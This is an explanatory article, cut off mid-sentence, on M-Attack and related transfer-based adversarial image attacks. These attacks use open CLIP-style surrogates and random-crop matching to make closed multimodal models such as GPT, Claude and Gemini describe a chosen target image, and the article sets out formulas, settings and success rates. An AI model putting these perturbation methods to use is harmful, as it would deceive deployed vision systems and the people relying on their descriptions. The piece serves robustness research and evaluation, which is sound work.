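# Random crop matching in image attacks on closed multimodal models

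## How can an image built on open models mislead a closed one?

Random crop matching is a method of altering a picture so that an AI model describes a different picture. It works against multimodal models, which are language models that take images as well as text, and in particular against closed ones such as the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, whose makers sell access but keep the internals private. The attacker starts from an ordinary image, the source, and picks a second one, the target. Small changes to the source then lead the closed model to report the content of the target, while a person still sees the source. The attacker computes these changes on open models, which anyone can download, and shows the closed model only the finished picture.

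Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced M-Attack, the first attack of this kind on closed models. It compares random crops of the source with the target, whereas earlier attacks compared whole images. Most of the method is older than the use of random crops, and those older parts explain why such an attack can work at all.

### The perturbation and its budget

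Neural networks that process images have a well-documented weakness: a change too slight for a person to notice, if someone chooses it carefully, can overturn the output. The technical name for such a change is an adversarial perturbation. If x_s stands for the source image and δ for the perturbation, the altered image is x_s + δ, and the attacker accepts a limit:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The left side is the largest change to any single pixel value. Each pixel has three values (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget ε is usually 16, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136. Many papers write this budget as 16/255. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change every value in the image at once. An image 224 pixels square, a common size in these experiments, has 150,528 values.

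A larger perturbation budget strengthens an attack less than one might expect. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested budgets from 2 to 64 on an open model. Larger budgets distorted the image more, but their effect on the model's answer levelled off, and the researchers chose 8. Most attacks on closed models use 16.

### Goals and access

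An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose beforehand. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the attackers altered a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair so that it would be described as a sketch of a Porsche, and the open model BLIP-2 captioned it as a pencil drawing of a sports car. Targeted attacks are harder to transfer between models. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that the perturbation has to convey the same content to models that are built differently, rather than just cause an error. Success rates for the two goals are therefore not comparable, which matters for some of the early results below.

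Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute a gradient, which shows whether to slightly raise or lower each pixel value to bring the output closer to the goal. An attacker with black-box access gets only the model's answers and can work around this in two ways.

Query-based attacks send the model many slightly different pictures and work out from the answers which changes help. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes such an attack on Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels images and returns a probability with each label, so that the attacker can follow the numbers downhill. A chat model usually returns a sentence and no such number. Zhao and colleagues made one up for the purpose. They let S(x) be the similarity between the model's answer to picture x and the sentence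 they wanted, and estimated the gradient from N random nearby pictures:

gradient ≈ (1/Nσ) · Σ [S(x + σu_n) − S(x)] · u_n

Here u_n is a random direction and σ is a small step. A direction gets a positive weight if it raises the similarity and a negative weight if it lowers it. The attack used 100 queries for each of 8 steps, so a single picture takes about 800 calls to the model. On a commercial service, those calls cost money and would presumably stand out in the logs.

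Transfer-based attacks avoid the queries. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, an open model with white-box access, and then shows the finished picture to the victim model. If the picture misleads the victim, the perturbation has transferred. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares this to the way a trained network generalises. The surrogates correspond to the training data and the victim to the test data. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one surrogate is like a network that has memorised its training set. Using an ensemble of several surrogates helps for the same reason that more training data does.

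### What a surrogate computes

The surrogates are mostly vision transformers, which divide an image into a fixed grid of non-overlapping squares called patches. The number at the end of a model's name is the patch width in pixels, so ViT-B/16 divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches, and ViT-B/32 divides it into 49. The network turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), adds information about the patch's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update every vector using all the others. The output is one vector for each patch, called a patch token, and usually one more, called the class or CLS token, which summarises the whole image. A single summary vector of this kind is called a global embedding.

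The encoder's training determines what the summary captures. Attackers most often use versions of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, as surrogates. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on a huge collection of captioned pictures from the internet. Each training step uses a batch of these pairs, and the objective pulls each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of the other captions in the batch. Pictures that people would caption alike therefore end up with similar embeddings even if they share hardly any pixels, such as a photograph of a tram by day and another of a tram by night. This makes CLIP very useful to an attacker, because moving an image's embedding roughly amounts to changing the caption that would fit it.

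"Close" here means a high cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

CS(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The value runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same direction. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, and the encoder gave the source image a = (4, 3) and the target image b = (−3, 4). Both vectors have length 5. The top of the fraction is 4 × (−3) + 3 × 4 = 0, so the similarity is 0. If a perturbation moves the source's embedding to (0, 5), the top becomes 0 × (−3) + 5 × 4 = 20, and the similarity rises to 20 / (5 × 5) = 0.8. The similarity would also be 0.8 if the embedding moved to (0, 10). Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

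### From the encoder to the answer

Changing a vision encoder's output can mislead a chatbot because the language model in most current systems works from that output, not from pixels. In the usual design, as Jia and colleagues describe it, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small connecting module translates these into the format that the language model uses for words, and the language model writes its answer from the translated vectors and the user's question. The connecting module is a small network of a few layers in the open model LLaVA and a more elaborate one, the Q-Former, in BLIP-2. With either module, if the encoder's output for the altered street scene resembles its output for a bowl of fruit, the language model has little other information about what the image shows.

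For many open models, the surrogate and the victim are closely related. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) tests LLaVA, Otter and OpenFlamingo, which use OpenAI's CLIP as their image encoder, and BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which use a variant called EVA-CLIP. An attack that works on CLIP is therefore more likely to work on all of them. With a closed model, the attacker does not know the encoder and has to assume that encoders from different makers represent images in broadly similar ways because they were trained on broadly similar material.

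An attack may also target a part of the image encoder's output that the language model doesn't use. LLaVA's language model, for example, receives the patch tokens and not the global embedding. An attack optimized only to shift the global embedding works on such a model to the extent that the patch tokens shift with it.

### Matching whole images

The baseline attack can now be put in one line. With f for the surrogate's image encoder and x_t for the target image, the attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

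maximise CS( f(x_s + δ), f(x_t) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The search starts from the unaltered image. The attacker computes the gradient of the similarity, moves every pixel value a small step up or down as the gradient indicates, cuts back any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. With an ensemble, the attacker averages the similarity over all surrogates. M-Attack and many competing attacks run for 300 rounds. With a step of 1 and an ε of 16, a value can reach its limit after 16 rounds, so much of the run is used to revise which values should go up and which should go down.

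This recipe became established through AttackVLM, which Zhao and colleagues presented in May 2023. Their attacker starts with a sentence that the victim should return. The attacker can pull the altered image towards the embedding of the sentence itself, since CLIP places texts and images in the same space, or have an image generator draw the sentence and pull towards the embedding of the drawing. The first option looks much better on the surrogate. With CLIP ViT-B/32, its altered images reached an average similarity of 0.570 to the sentence, against 0.302 for the second option. But the generated drawings themselves scored only 0.313, so the first option's images matched the sentence far better than actual pictures of it did, which is suspicious.

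The order reversed on the victim models. Zhao and colleagues measured the similarity between the victim's answer and the target sentence, again with CLIP encoders. For MiniGPT-4 it was 0.417 with unaltered images, 0.443 when they matched image to text, and 0.522 when they matched image to image. For UniDiffuser the three figures were 0.402, 0.656 and 0.700. LLaVA's scores barely changed (0.388, 0.397, 0.400). The researchers attributed the reversal to overfitting, and later attacks adopted image-to-image matching. The evidence is limited, however, because every victim was an open model and one cannot tell from an average similarity of 0.522 how many answers named the target.

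Attacks on closed models followed within months. In September 2023, *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues) tested Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, with a method called SSA-CWA. SSA varies the image's frequency spectrum during the search so that the perturbation depends less on one exact rendering. CWA, which comes from Chen and colleagues, looks for a perturbation that is close to the best solution for every surrogate at once, in a region where small shifts barely weaken it. The attack used three image encoders as surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16. Bard got the main object wrong in 22 of 100 images and refused to answer on 5.

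It is easy to mistake that 22% for a targeted result. The attack had no target image. It maximised the distance between the altered image's embedding and that of the original,

maximise Σ_i ‖ f_i(x_s + δ) − f_i(x_s) ‖²

where i runs over the surrogates, and any wrong object counted. Bard took a panda's face for a painting of a woman's face, but nobody had asked for a woman. The same 100 images misled GPT-4V in 45% of cases, the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot in 86% and Bing Chat in 26%. Bing Chat also rejected 30% of them because it detected noise, so a budget of 16 does not guarantee that a change goes unnoticed.

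In the Bard study, Dong and colleagues also tried to attack through complete open multimodal models, language model included, by making them return a chosen sentence. This misled Bard only 10% of the time. They guess that vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do, which would make the encoder the better place to attack. In a trial on 20 images, no single surrogate encoder exceeded 5%, pairs reached 10 to 15%, and all three together reached 20%. This is at most a hint that combining encoders helps, since the difference between 5% and 20% is only three images.

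### Scoring a targeted attack

Bard's examiners only had to decide whether the main object was wrong. A targeted attack needs a finer measure because an answer can partly match the target. Most work since 2025 uses the procedure of Li and colleagues. The victim model describes the altered image and, separately, the target image. A second language model, the judge, then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The judge is instructed to ignore fine details and focus on whether both texts describe the same thing. A score of 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject from a different angle or with details missing, 0.3 to 0.5 means the same general theme but a different description, and anything up to 0.2 means unrelated subjects.

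Three measures come out of this procedure and a companion test:

- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images whose score passes a threshold. Li and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, raised it to 0.5, on the grounds that both images should then have the same subject.
- Average similarity (AvgSim) is the mean of the scores, with no threshold.
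- The keyword matching rate (KMR) relies on keywords that people have assigned to each target image, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". A language model looks for them in the victim's description and accepts near-synonyms. KMR is the share of images for which the description contains at least a quarter, at least half, or all of the keywords, and papers report it at these three thresholds (0.25, 0.5 and 1.0).

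The same description can count as a success or a failure depending on the threshold, as an invented example shows. Suppose the victim model describes the target image as "A brown dog leaps for a red frisbee on a beach", and the altered image as "Children kick a ball around on a sandy beach". Both describe play on a beach, but the second leaves out the dog and the frisbee. A judge that follows the instructions might give a score of 0.4, so the attack would succeed at a threshold of 0.3 but fail at 0.5. If the keywords are "dog", "frisbee" and "beach", the second description contains one of the three, which passes at a threshold of 0.25 but fails at 0.5 and 1.0.

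Partial matches are common. When Li and colleagues tested M-Attack against GPT-4o on 1,000 images, the success rate was 87% at a threshold of 0.3 and 61% at 0.5. About a quarter of the images passed only the lower threshold, meaning that GPT-4o described something related to the target but not the target's subject.

Even by the lenient threshold, whole-image matching does badly on closed models. Li and colleagues ran AttackVLM with three different surrogates and recorded success rates of 0 to 2% on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 0 to 3% on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. SSA-CWA, which both teams ran as a targeted attack, succeeded 4 to 9% of the time on the three older models and 11 to 17% on the three newer ones.

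In 2025 experiments by Jia and colleagues, AttackVLM succeeded 39.7% of the time on GPT-4o with a surrogate for which Li and colleagues report 2%. Jia and colleagues used more images and different targets, but also the stricter threshold, which should have lowered the rate. With the ViT-B/32 surrogate their rate was only 5.3%, and on Claude 3.5 it was no higher than 5% with any surrogate. Whole-image matching may therefore be somewhat less ineffective than the other two papers suggest, at least against GPT-4o and with a lucky choice of surrogate.

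## How does crop matching work, step by step?

M-Attack uses the same search loop as whole-image matching, but in each of its 300 rounds, the encoder receives a random crop of the altered image instead of the whole image. There is still only one perturbation, the same size as the source image, and each round updates the part that the crop covers.

### One round of the search

A round has five steps:

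1. The attacker draws a random rectangle inside the current altered image. Its position, area and proportions vary within set limits.
2. The attacker enlarges the rectangle to the encoder's input size, for instance 224 × 224 pixels.
3. Each surrogate turns the enlarged crop and the target image into global embeddings. The attacker computes the cosine similarity of the two and averages it over the surrogates.
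4. A gradient calculation traces this average back through the encoders and the enlargement to the pixels of the altered image.
5. Every pixel value inside the rectangle moves one step up or down, whichever raises the average, and the attacker cuts back any change that exceeds the perturbation budget.

Write T_i for the cropping and enlarging in round i, and f_1 to f_m for the image encoders of the m surrogates. The quantity from step 3 is then

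S_i(δ) = (1/m) Σ_j CS( f_j(T_i(x_s + δ)), f_j(x_t) )

and steps 4 and 5 together are

δ_{i+1} = clip( δ_i + α · sign(∇S_i(δ_i)), −ε, ε )

Here ∇S_i is the gradient, α is the step size (usually 1), and "clip" replaces anything below −ε with −ε and anything above ε with ε. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient. Suppose that, for one red value, the slopes on three surrogates are 0.004, −0.001 and 0.003. Their average is 0.002, which is positive, so the red value rises by 1, as it would if the average were a hundred times larger.

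Each pixel of the enlarged crop is a weighted average of a few neighbouring pixels of the altered image, so the gradient can pass back through the enlargement using the same weights.

These formulas describe local-global matching, where the target stays whole. In local-local matching, the attacker also draws a random crop of the target in every round, so f_j(x_t) becomes f_j(T′_i(x_t)), where T′_i is the target crop. Zhao and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper on M-Attack-V2, the successor to M-Attack, that the source crop determines which pixels change and how they appear in the encoder's input, while the target crop only moves the embedding that those pixels are supposed to match.

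No single S_i is what the attacker ultimately wants to raise, since it depends on one arbitrary crop. The real aim is a high average over all the crops that might come up:

maximise E_T[ (1/m) Σ_j CS( f_j(T(x_s + δ)), f_j(x_t) ) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

E_T stands for the average over random crops T. There are far too many possible crops to compute it exactly, so M-Attack estimates it roughly from one crop per round. Li and colleagues want these crops to overlap but also to differ enough that each covers some new part of the image. Any two crops will overlap if each is more than half the image's width and more than half its height.

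### Two pixels over five rounds

An invented example shows what cropping changes. The source image is 224 pixels square, and every crop is a square 158 pixels wide, about half the image's area. One pixel is at the centre, 112 pixels from the left and top edges, and its red value starts at 120. Another is near the top left corner, 20 pixels from the same two edges, and its red value starts at 200. The step size is 1, and the surrogate is ViT-B/16, which divides its input into a grid of 14 × 14 patches.

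| Round | Top left corner of the crop | Patch that contains the centre pixel | Centre pixel | Pixel near the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 120 | 200 |
| 1 | (30, 40) | column 8, row 7 | 121 | 200 |
| 2 | (5, 12) | column 10, row 9 | 120 | 199 |
| 3 | (50, 8) | column 6, row 10 | 121 | 199 |
| 4 | (61, 30) | column 5, row 8 | 122 | 199 |
| 5 | (18, 2) | column 9, row 10 | 123 | 198 |

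The centre pixel changes in every round because every crop of this size contains it. The pixel near the corner changes only in rounds 2 and 5. In the other rounds it lies outside the crop and doesn't affect the similarity, so its gradient is zero and its value stays the same. Two rounds out of five is more than the average. A crop has 67 possible positions in each direction and contains this pixel only if it starts within the first 21 in both directions, which happens about one time in ten, or some 30 times in 300 rounds. The outermost corner pixel changes on average once in 4,489 rounds. M-Attack also varies the size of its crops, and larger crops reach the corners more often, so the actual difference between centre and corner is smaller than in this example.

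Random cropping also moves the centre pixel around the encoder's grid. In five rounds, the pixel falls in five different patches, each time with somewhat different surroundings. Whole-image matching would put it in column 8, row 8 in all 300 rounds, with the same neighbours in its patch.

The steps from each round add up. After five rounds the centre value has gone up four times and down once, so its net change is +3. Changes that raise the similarity for most crops accumulate until they reach the limit, while changes that help with one crop and hurt with the next cancel out. The attacker then adds the finished perturbation to the source image and shows the victim model the full, uncropped image.

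As a side effect, the perturbation builds up more in the middle of the image than at the margins. This would happen with any picture, because the geometry of random cropping means that crops cover the middle more often. The abstract of the M-Attack paper describes the method as concentrating the changes on "semantically rich areas", and photographs usually do have their subject near the middle.

### What the failed perturbations looked like

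Li and colleagues developed crop matching after examining altered images that had failed to mislead closed models. The perturbation values were distributed almost uniformly, as if drawn at random from the permitted range. The attacks relied too heavily on similarity between whole images, and the models often gave vague answers, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract" instead of describing the target's content. The researchers concluded that the models ignored or misread the perturbations because they contained too little recognisable detail, and they introduced crop matching to add it.

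The vague answers only partly support this diagnosis. They made up between 6% and 76% of the failures, depending on the attack and the victim model. The diagnosis fits well at 76%, because the model evidently detected a disturbance but could not tell what it showed. Where the share was only 6%, the model must have failed differently in almost all cases, presumably by describing the source image.

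The near-uniform statistics are weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues list the average size of the perturbation for each attack. If their figures are fractions of the full pixel range, M-Attack changes a pixel value by 7.7 on average, AttackVLM by 8.7 to 9.2, and SSA-CWA by 15.0. Values spread evenly between −16 and 16 would average 8 in size. By this measure M-Attack, the most successful of the three, comes closest to an even spread, while SSA-CWA pushes nearly every value to its limit. Different distributions can have the same average, so Li and colleagues may have seen a difference that these figures don't show. Still, it seems doubtful that an even spread of values makes a perturbation fail.

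Nearly random steps could also produce an even spread of values. If a value moved up or down by coin toss in every round and could not pass the limits of its range, then after 300 rounds it would be about equally likely to end up anywhere in that range. M-Attack's steps come fairly close to this, since Zhao and colleagues found almost no similarity between the gradients of two crops unless the crops cover nearly the same area.

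### The comparison of March 2025

Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on 100 pairs of source and target images, with a perturbation budget of 16 and a success threshold of 0.3. They compared it with several older attacks, among them AnyAttack, which trains a network on a large collection of images to produce perturbations. These were the success rates:

| Victim model | AnyAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|
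| GPT-4o | 42% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 48% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 | 23% | 29% |

M-Attack's advantage on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 is far too large to be due to chance. Its success rate also exceeded 90% on GPT-4.5 and o1, so o1's long reasoning before it answers gave little protection. M-Attack needed smaller changes to the image than AnyAttack did.

On Claude 3.5, by contrast, the gap is 6 points, or six images out of 100, which could easily be luck. M-Attack also reached 29% with a step size of 0.75, which the researchers used only for Claude. With a step size of 1, as for the other models, it reached 26%. So in March 2025 there was no good evidence that crop matching worked better on Claude than the best older method, although whole-image matching did much worse than either. Among the newer models in the 2026 tests, however, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was far easier to mislead with M-Attack than GPT-6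 Astra.

Even the GPT-4o figure is probably a little high, given the 87% in the larger run on 1,000 images.

We can't credit the crops with all of M-Attack's gain over AttackVLM, because M-Attack also uses an ensemble of surrogates with different patch sizes, while AttackVLM ran with one surrogate at a time. According to Li and colleagues, the crops and the ensemble have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

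### Other ways to take the step

The update rule above forgets each gradient as soon as it has used it. Two common alternatives keep a memory. MI-FGSM adds momentum, which means that it steps according to a running sum of past gradients:

μ_{i+1} = γ μ_i + g_i / ‖g_i‖₁

δ_{i+1} = clip( δ_i + α · sign(μ_{i+1}), −ε, ε )

Here g_i is the gradient of round i, ‖g_i‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values, and γ sets how slowly old gradients fade. The other alternative is projected gradient descent (PGD) with Adam, an optimiser normally used to train networks. Adam also keeps a running average of the gradients, but divides it by the typical size of the gradient at each pixel value. The steps can therefore differ in length, and a few very large gradients don't dominate the average.

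When the attack uses random crops instead of whole images, momentum can change pixels outside the current crop. In the example above, the pixel near the corner stayed at 199 in rounds 3 and 4 because it lay outside the crop. With momentum, its value would have kept falling in both rounds because of its gradient from round 2. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a replay of earlier crops.

Li and colleagues obtained similar results for M-Attack with all three rules, so the attack does not depend on a particular optimiser. Results varied more for M-Attack-V2, which averages the gradients of ten crops in every round. Its success rates without memory, with momentum and with Adam were 98%, 96% and 99% on GPT-4o; 90%, 87% and 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro; and 46%, 57% and 67% on Claude 3.7, the hardest of the three models to attack. Nearly every image succeeded on GPT-4o, which left little room for the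 success rates to differ. The difference was larger on the stricter keyword measure, where GPT-4o's descriptions contained all of the target's keywords for 40% of the images with Adam and 19% without memory.

### Earlier attacks that used crops

Random transformations have a long history in this field. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted altered images and objects that would still mislead a classifier after someone photographed them from a new angle. A classifier is a network that picks one label from a fixed list. Their method, expectation over transformation, maximises the average

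E_t[ log P(y | t(x′)) ]

where x′ is the altered image, t is a random transformation such as a rotation, a rescaling or added noise, and P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen label y. As in M-Attack, each step draws fresh transformations and follows the gradient through them. The best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

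M-Attack's objective has the same form, with crops as the transformations and similarity to a target image in place of the label's probability. M-Attack uses the crops only to guide the search, in the hope that a perturbation that works under many crops will also work on an unfamiliar model. Athalye and colleagues, by contrast, chose transformations that a camera would produce, and they had full access to the classifier they were attacking.

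Random crops and CLIP were first used together outside adversarial research, in a program that draws pictures from a written description. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) compared random crops of the unfinished picture with CLIP's embedding of the text, because the gradient from a single view was too noisy. The program averaged over many crops in each step, as M-Attack-V2 does but M-Attack does not. Crowson and colleagues worried that a crop might cut out an important object, but found that this caused no trouble in practice. The program has no perturbation budget because its changes to the picture don't need to be hidden.

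The closest targeted attack is the self-universality attack by Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*. They had noticed that perturbations which also work when someone adds them to other images tend to transfer better between models. Optimising over many images is laborious, so they used different regions of one image instead. Their attack and M-Attack both take random crops and enlarge them, but they add the perturbation at different points:

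self-universality: T(x_s) + δ

M-Attack: T(x_s + δ)

The self-universality attack crops the clean image, enlarges the crop, and then adds the whole perturbation to it. The background changes each round, but the perturbation keeps its position and size, and every part of it is updated. M-Attack crops the image after adding the perturbation, so the perturbation is cut, shifted and enlarged along with the background, and only the part inside the crop is updated.

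The two attacks also pull towards different things. Wei and colleagues' target is a class label. They add up the classification errors for the whole altered image and for the crop, and subtract a small term that rewards similarity between the two:

minimise J(x_s + δ, y) + J(T(x_s) + δ, y) − λ · CS( h(x_s + δ), h(T(x_s) + δ) )

J is the classification error with respect to the label y, h is the output of a middle layer of the surrogate, and λ is 0.001. The similarity here is between two versions of the source image, and no target image is used.

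On average over four surrogate classifiers, the crops alone raised this attack's targeted success rate on unseen classifiers only from 9.8% to 10.9%, and adding the similarity term raised it to 15.6%. Of the sizes that Wei and colleagues tried, crops covering between a tenth and a fifth of the image's area worked best. The position of the crops hardly mattered. With ResNet50 as the victim, the success rate was 33.0% for crops from the centre and 33.6% for crops from the corners. That is plausible for a method that applies the full perturbation every time, but position may matter more in M-Attack, where the crop determines which pixels change. A later attack, *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024), used the same idea with stronger transformations and without comparing the crop to the whole image.

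A month before M-Attack, *MAA* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2025) cropped the perturbation together with the image. It enlarged the altered image and slid a window across it, partly because a vision transformer can miss details that straddle the border between two patches. But the attack is untargeted. It pushes the embeddings of the crops away from those of the clean image at several layers of the encoder, and it was tested on open encoders such as CLIP.

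Targeted attempts on closed chatbots also predate M-Attack. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) moved images towards the CLIP embedding of a target image and tested them on GPT-4, Copilot, Claude 3 and Gemini. Its budgets ranged from 20 to 100, all above the usual 16.

M-Attack's novelty is narrower than its results might suggest. Li and colleagues acknowledge in the published abstract that others had already used "the naive source-target matching method", but claim to be the first to analyse closely how the search relates to the image's meaning. The combination of steps was also new. M-Attack crops the altered image with the perturbation already in it, moves the crop's embedding towards that of a chosen target image on several surrogates at once, and keeps the perturbation within a budget of 16.

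## Which image must be cropped, and how large should the crops be?

Li and colleagues tested whether M-Attack needs to crop both the source and the target. They compared local-local and local-global matching with two variants that leave the source whole. Global-local matching crops only the target, and global-global matching crops neither image, as in earlier attacks.

### Cropping the source or the target

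Cropping the source image is essential, but cropping the target is close to optional. The two variants that crop the source did about equally well, while the two that leave it whole failed on most images. In a second test, Li and colleagues removed one part of the full attack at a time, and removing the target crop made only a marginal difference.

Global-local matching fails even though it takes a new random crop of the target every round, which changes the embedding that the attack pulls towards. Evidently, the randomness has to affect how the altered image enters the encoder.

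Li and colleagues contradict themselves about whether cropping the target image helps on Claude 3.5. In the main text, local-local matching is slightly ahead of local-global matching, but they call the gap insignificant. In the appendix, local-global matching is ahead, and they take this as a sign that Claude responds more to consistent meaning than to fine detail. M-Attack succeeded on only about a quarter of the images on Claude, so a lead of a few images could be due to chance and is too small to support a theory of how Claude processes images.

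Later attacks have mostly made the target crop milder or changed what it contains. In M-Attack-V2, Zhao and colleagues use target crops that keep 90 to 100% of the image's area, because they found that large changes to the target destabilise the search. They also add random mirroring and rotations of up to 15 degrees. A square crop with 90% of the area of a 224-pixel image is still 213 pixels wide.

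Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, build on M-Attack's random crops but vary the target's resolution. For the first 100 rounds, they shrink the target to 56 × 56 pixels and enlarge it again, which leaves uniform blocks 4 pixels wide. The next 100 rounds use 112 × 112 pixels and the last 100 use the full 224 × 224. These stages are meant to fix the rough layout before adding details. Without them, the average success rate on five victim models fell from 81.4% to 77.6%, with a drop of between 1 and 7 points on every model. The test used 100 image pairs per model and a threshold of 0.5. The effect is probably real, but small compared with the loss from leaving the source uncropped.

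The target crop can also depend on what the target shows. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, look for a single perturbation that works on any source image. In each round they compare a random source crop with several random target crops and one target crop centred on the point where a surrogate model's attention is highest. They expect this point to carry the most meaning. Their full attack beat the best earlier attack of its kind by 23.7 points on GPT-4o, on images not used in the search. It also has other new components, so the attention-guided crop can't be credited with the whole gain.

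### Rotation, translation and colour

If the source has to vary from round to round, other kinds of variation might work as well as cropping. Li and colleagues compared their crops with transformations commonly used to vary training images. Rotation and translation, which slides the image sideways or up and down, gave decent results. Colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, colour and similar properties, had a much lower success rate. They also tested shear, which slants the image, but did not put it in either group when discussing the results.

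Their explanation is that rotation and translation behave like crops because they move part of the image out of the frame, so the encoder receives only a region of it, whereas colour jitter leaves the whole image in place. This fits the results, but the benefit could also come from moving the remaining pixels to different patches of the encoder's grid. A crop has both effects and also enlarges the remaining pixels. Rotation and translation have both effects without enlarging anything, and colour jitter has neither. The comparison therefore suggests that enlargement is not necessary, but it can't show which of the other two effects produces the benefit.

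Colour changes can help in some attacks. In each round, Jia and colleagues (2026) make five versions of the altered image, with between a quarter and four times the original brightness. They also multiply the red, green and blue values by separate random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and average the gradients of the five versions. This raised the average success rate on six closed models from 67.5% to 85.5%.

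The two results are compatible, because Li and colleagues used colour jitter instead of crops, whereas Jia and colleagues added colour changes to an attack that already matches patches as well as whole images. Their formulas don't include cropping, but the attack extends FOA-Attack, which does crop, so they probably used the colour changes together with crops. Part of the gain may have little to do with colour, since Admix, an older method that blends other images into the altered one, reached 81.8% in the same test, also with five versions per round.

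### Four ranges of crop size

Li and colleagues compared four ranges of crop size. They give a crop's scale as a share of the image's area, so [0.1, 0.4] means each crop covers 10% to 40% of the image. The last three columns of the table give their success rates. The second and third columns are calculations for a 224-by-224-pixel image, assuming that crops are square and every area within the range is equally likely.

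| Crop scale | Crop width in pixels | Rounds that change an average pixel, out of 300 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.1, 0.4] | 71–142 | 75 | 57% | 63% | 0% |
| [0.1, 0.9] | 71–213 | 150 | 90% | 81% | 12% |
| [0.5, 0.9] | 158–213 | 210 | 95% | 85% | 22% |
| [0.5, 1.0] | 158–224 | 225 | 95% | 78% | 26% |

Using only small crops clearly works worse. Including larger crops as well recovers most of the loss on GPT-4o and Gemini, and excluding small crops seems to help mainly on Claude. Results on the keyword measure were similar. With the three ranges that include large crops, GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least half of the target's keywords for 54 to 59% of the images, and Gemini's did for 53 to 56%. With only small crops, in the range [0.1, 0.4], the figures were 35% for GPT-4o and 38% for Gemini.

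Each round changes only the pixels inside the crop, so small crops change each pixel fewer times on average in the same number of rounds. With [0.1, 0.4], an average pixel changes 75 times (third column), a third as often as with [0.5, 1.0]. Small crops may therefore do badly partly because the search stops too early.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues makes this plausible. They kept the large crops but cut the step size from 1 to 0.25, and the success rates fell to 71% on GPT-4o, 58% on Gemini and 7% on Claude. In that run, an average pixel value moved by a total of at most 225 × 0.25 ≈ 56, counting movements in both directions, compared with at most 75 in the run with small crops. Success rates fell by similar amounts in the two runs, except on GPT-4o, where small crops did noticeably worse. Running the small crops for 900 rounds would show how much of their disadvantage remains when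 each pixel changes as often as it does with large crops.

A second attack, *Mosaic* (2026), gives some support for moderate crops, although its goal is different. Moderate crops produced better results than very small crops or no cropping.

### What 100 images can separate

Each percentage in the table comes from 100 images, so small differences mean little. If two settings both have a true success rate of about 50% and each is tested on its own random sample of 100 images, their measured rates will differ by up to 14 points in 95% of comparisons. This margin is about 11 points when the true rates are near 80%, and about 8 points when they are near 90%.

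By this standard, [0.1, 0.4] is worse than every other range. On Claude, the 14-point difference between [0.1, 0.9] and [0.5, 1.0] is probably real too, since the margin at such low rates is about 11 points. But the differences between [0.5, 0.9] and [0.5, 1.0] are too small to rank them. The first is 7 points ahead on Gemini, the second is 4 points ahead on Claude, and they are level on GPT-4o. Li and colleagues chose [0.5, 1.0] for their other experiments, and these results neither contradict that choice nor strongly support it.

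Counting how many of the same 100 images changed from failure to success, and how many changed back, would be more informative than comparing totals alone. A lead of 7 points would be fairly convincing if seven images had improved and none had got worse, but it would mean very little if 20 had improved and 13 had got worse.

Repeated tests can vary by even more than these margins. Zhao and colleagues report success rates of 58%, 72% and 76% for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna in three different comparisons, each using 100 images and nominally the same settings. The rate was 61% on 1,000 images. The 18-point spread across the 100-image tests is larger than most gaps between the three better crop ranges.

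### When crops overlap

Li and colleagues prefer large crops because they want crops to overlap, which keeps the content consistent, and to add new area, which gives the perturbation varied detail. For two crops A and B, they write these two conditions as

A ∩ B ≠ ∅

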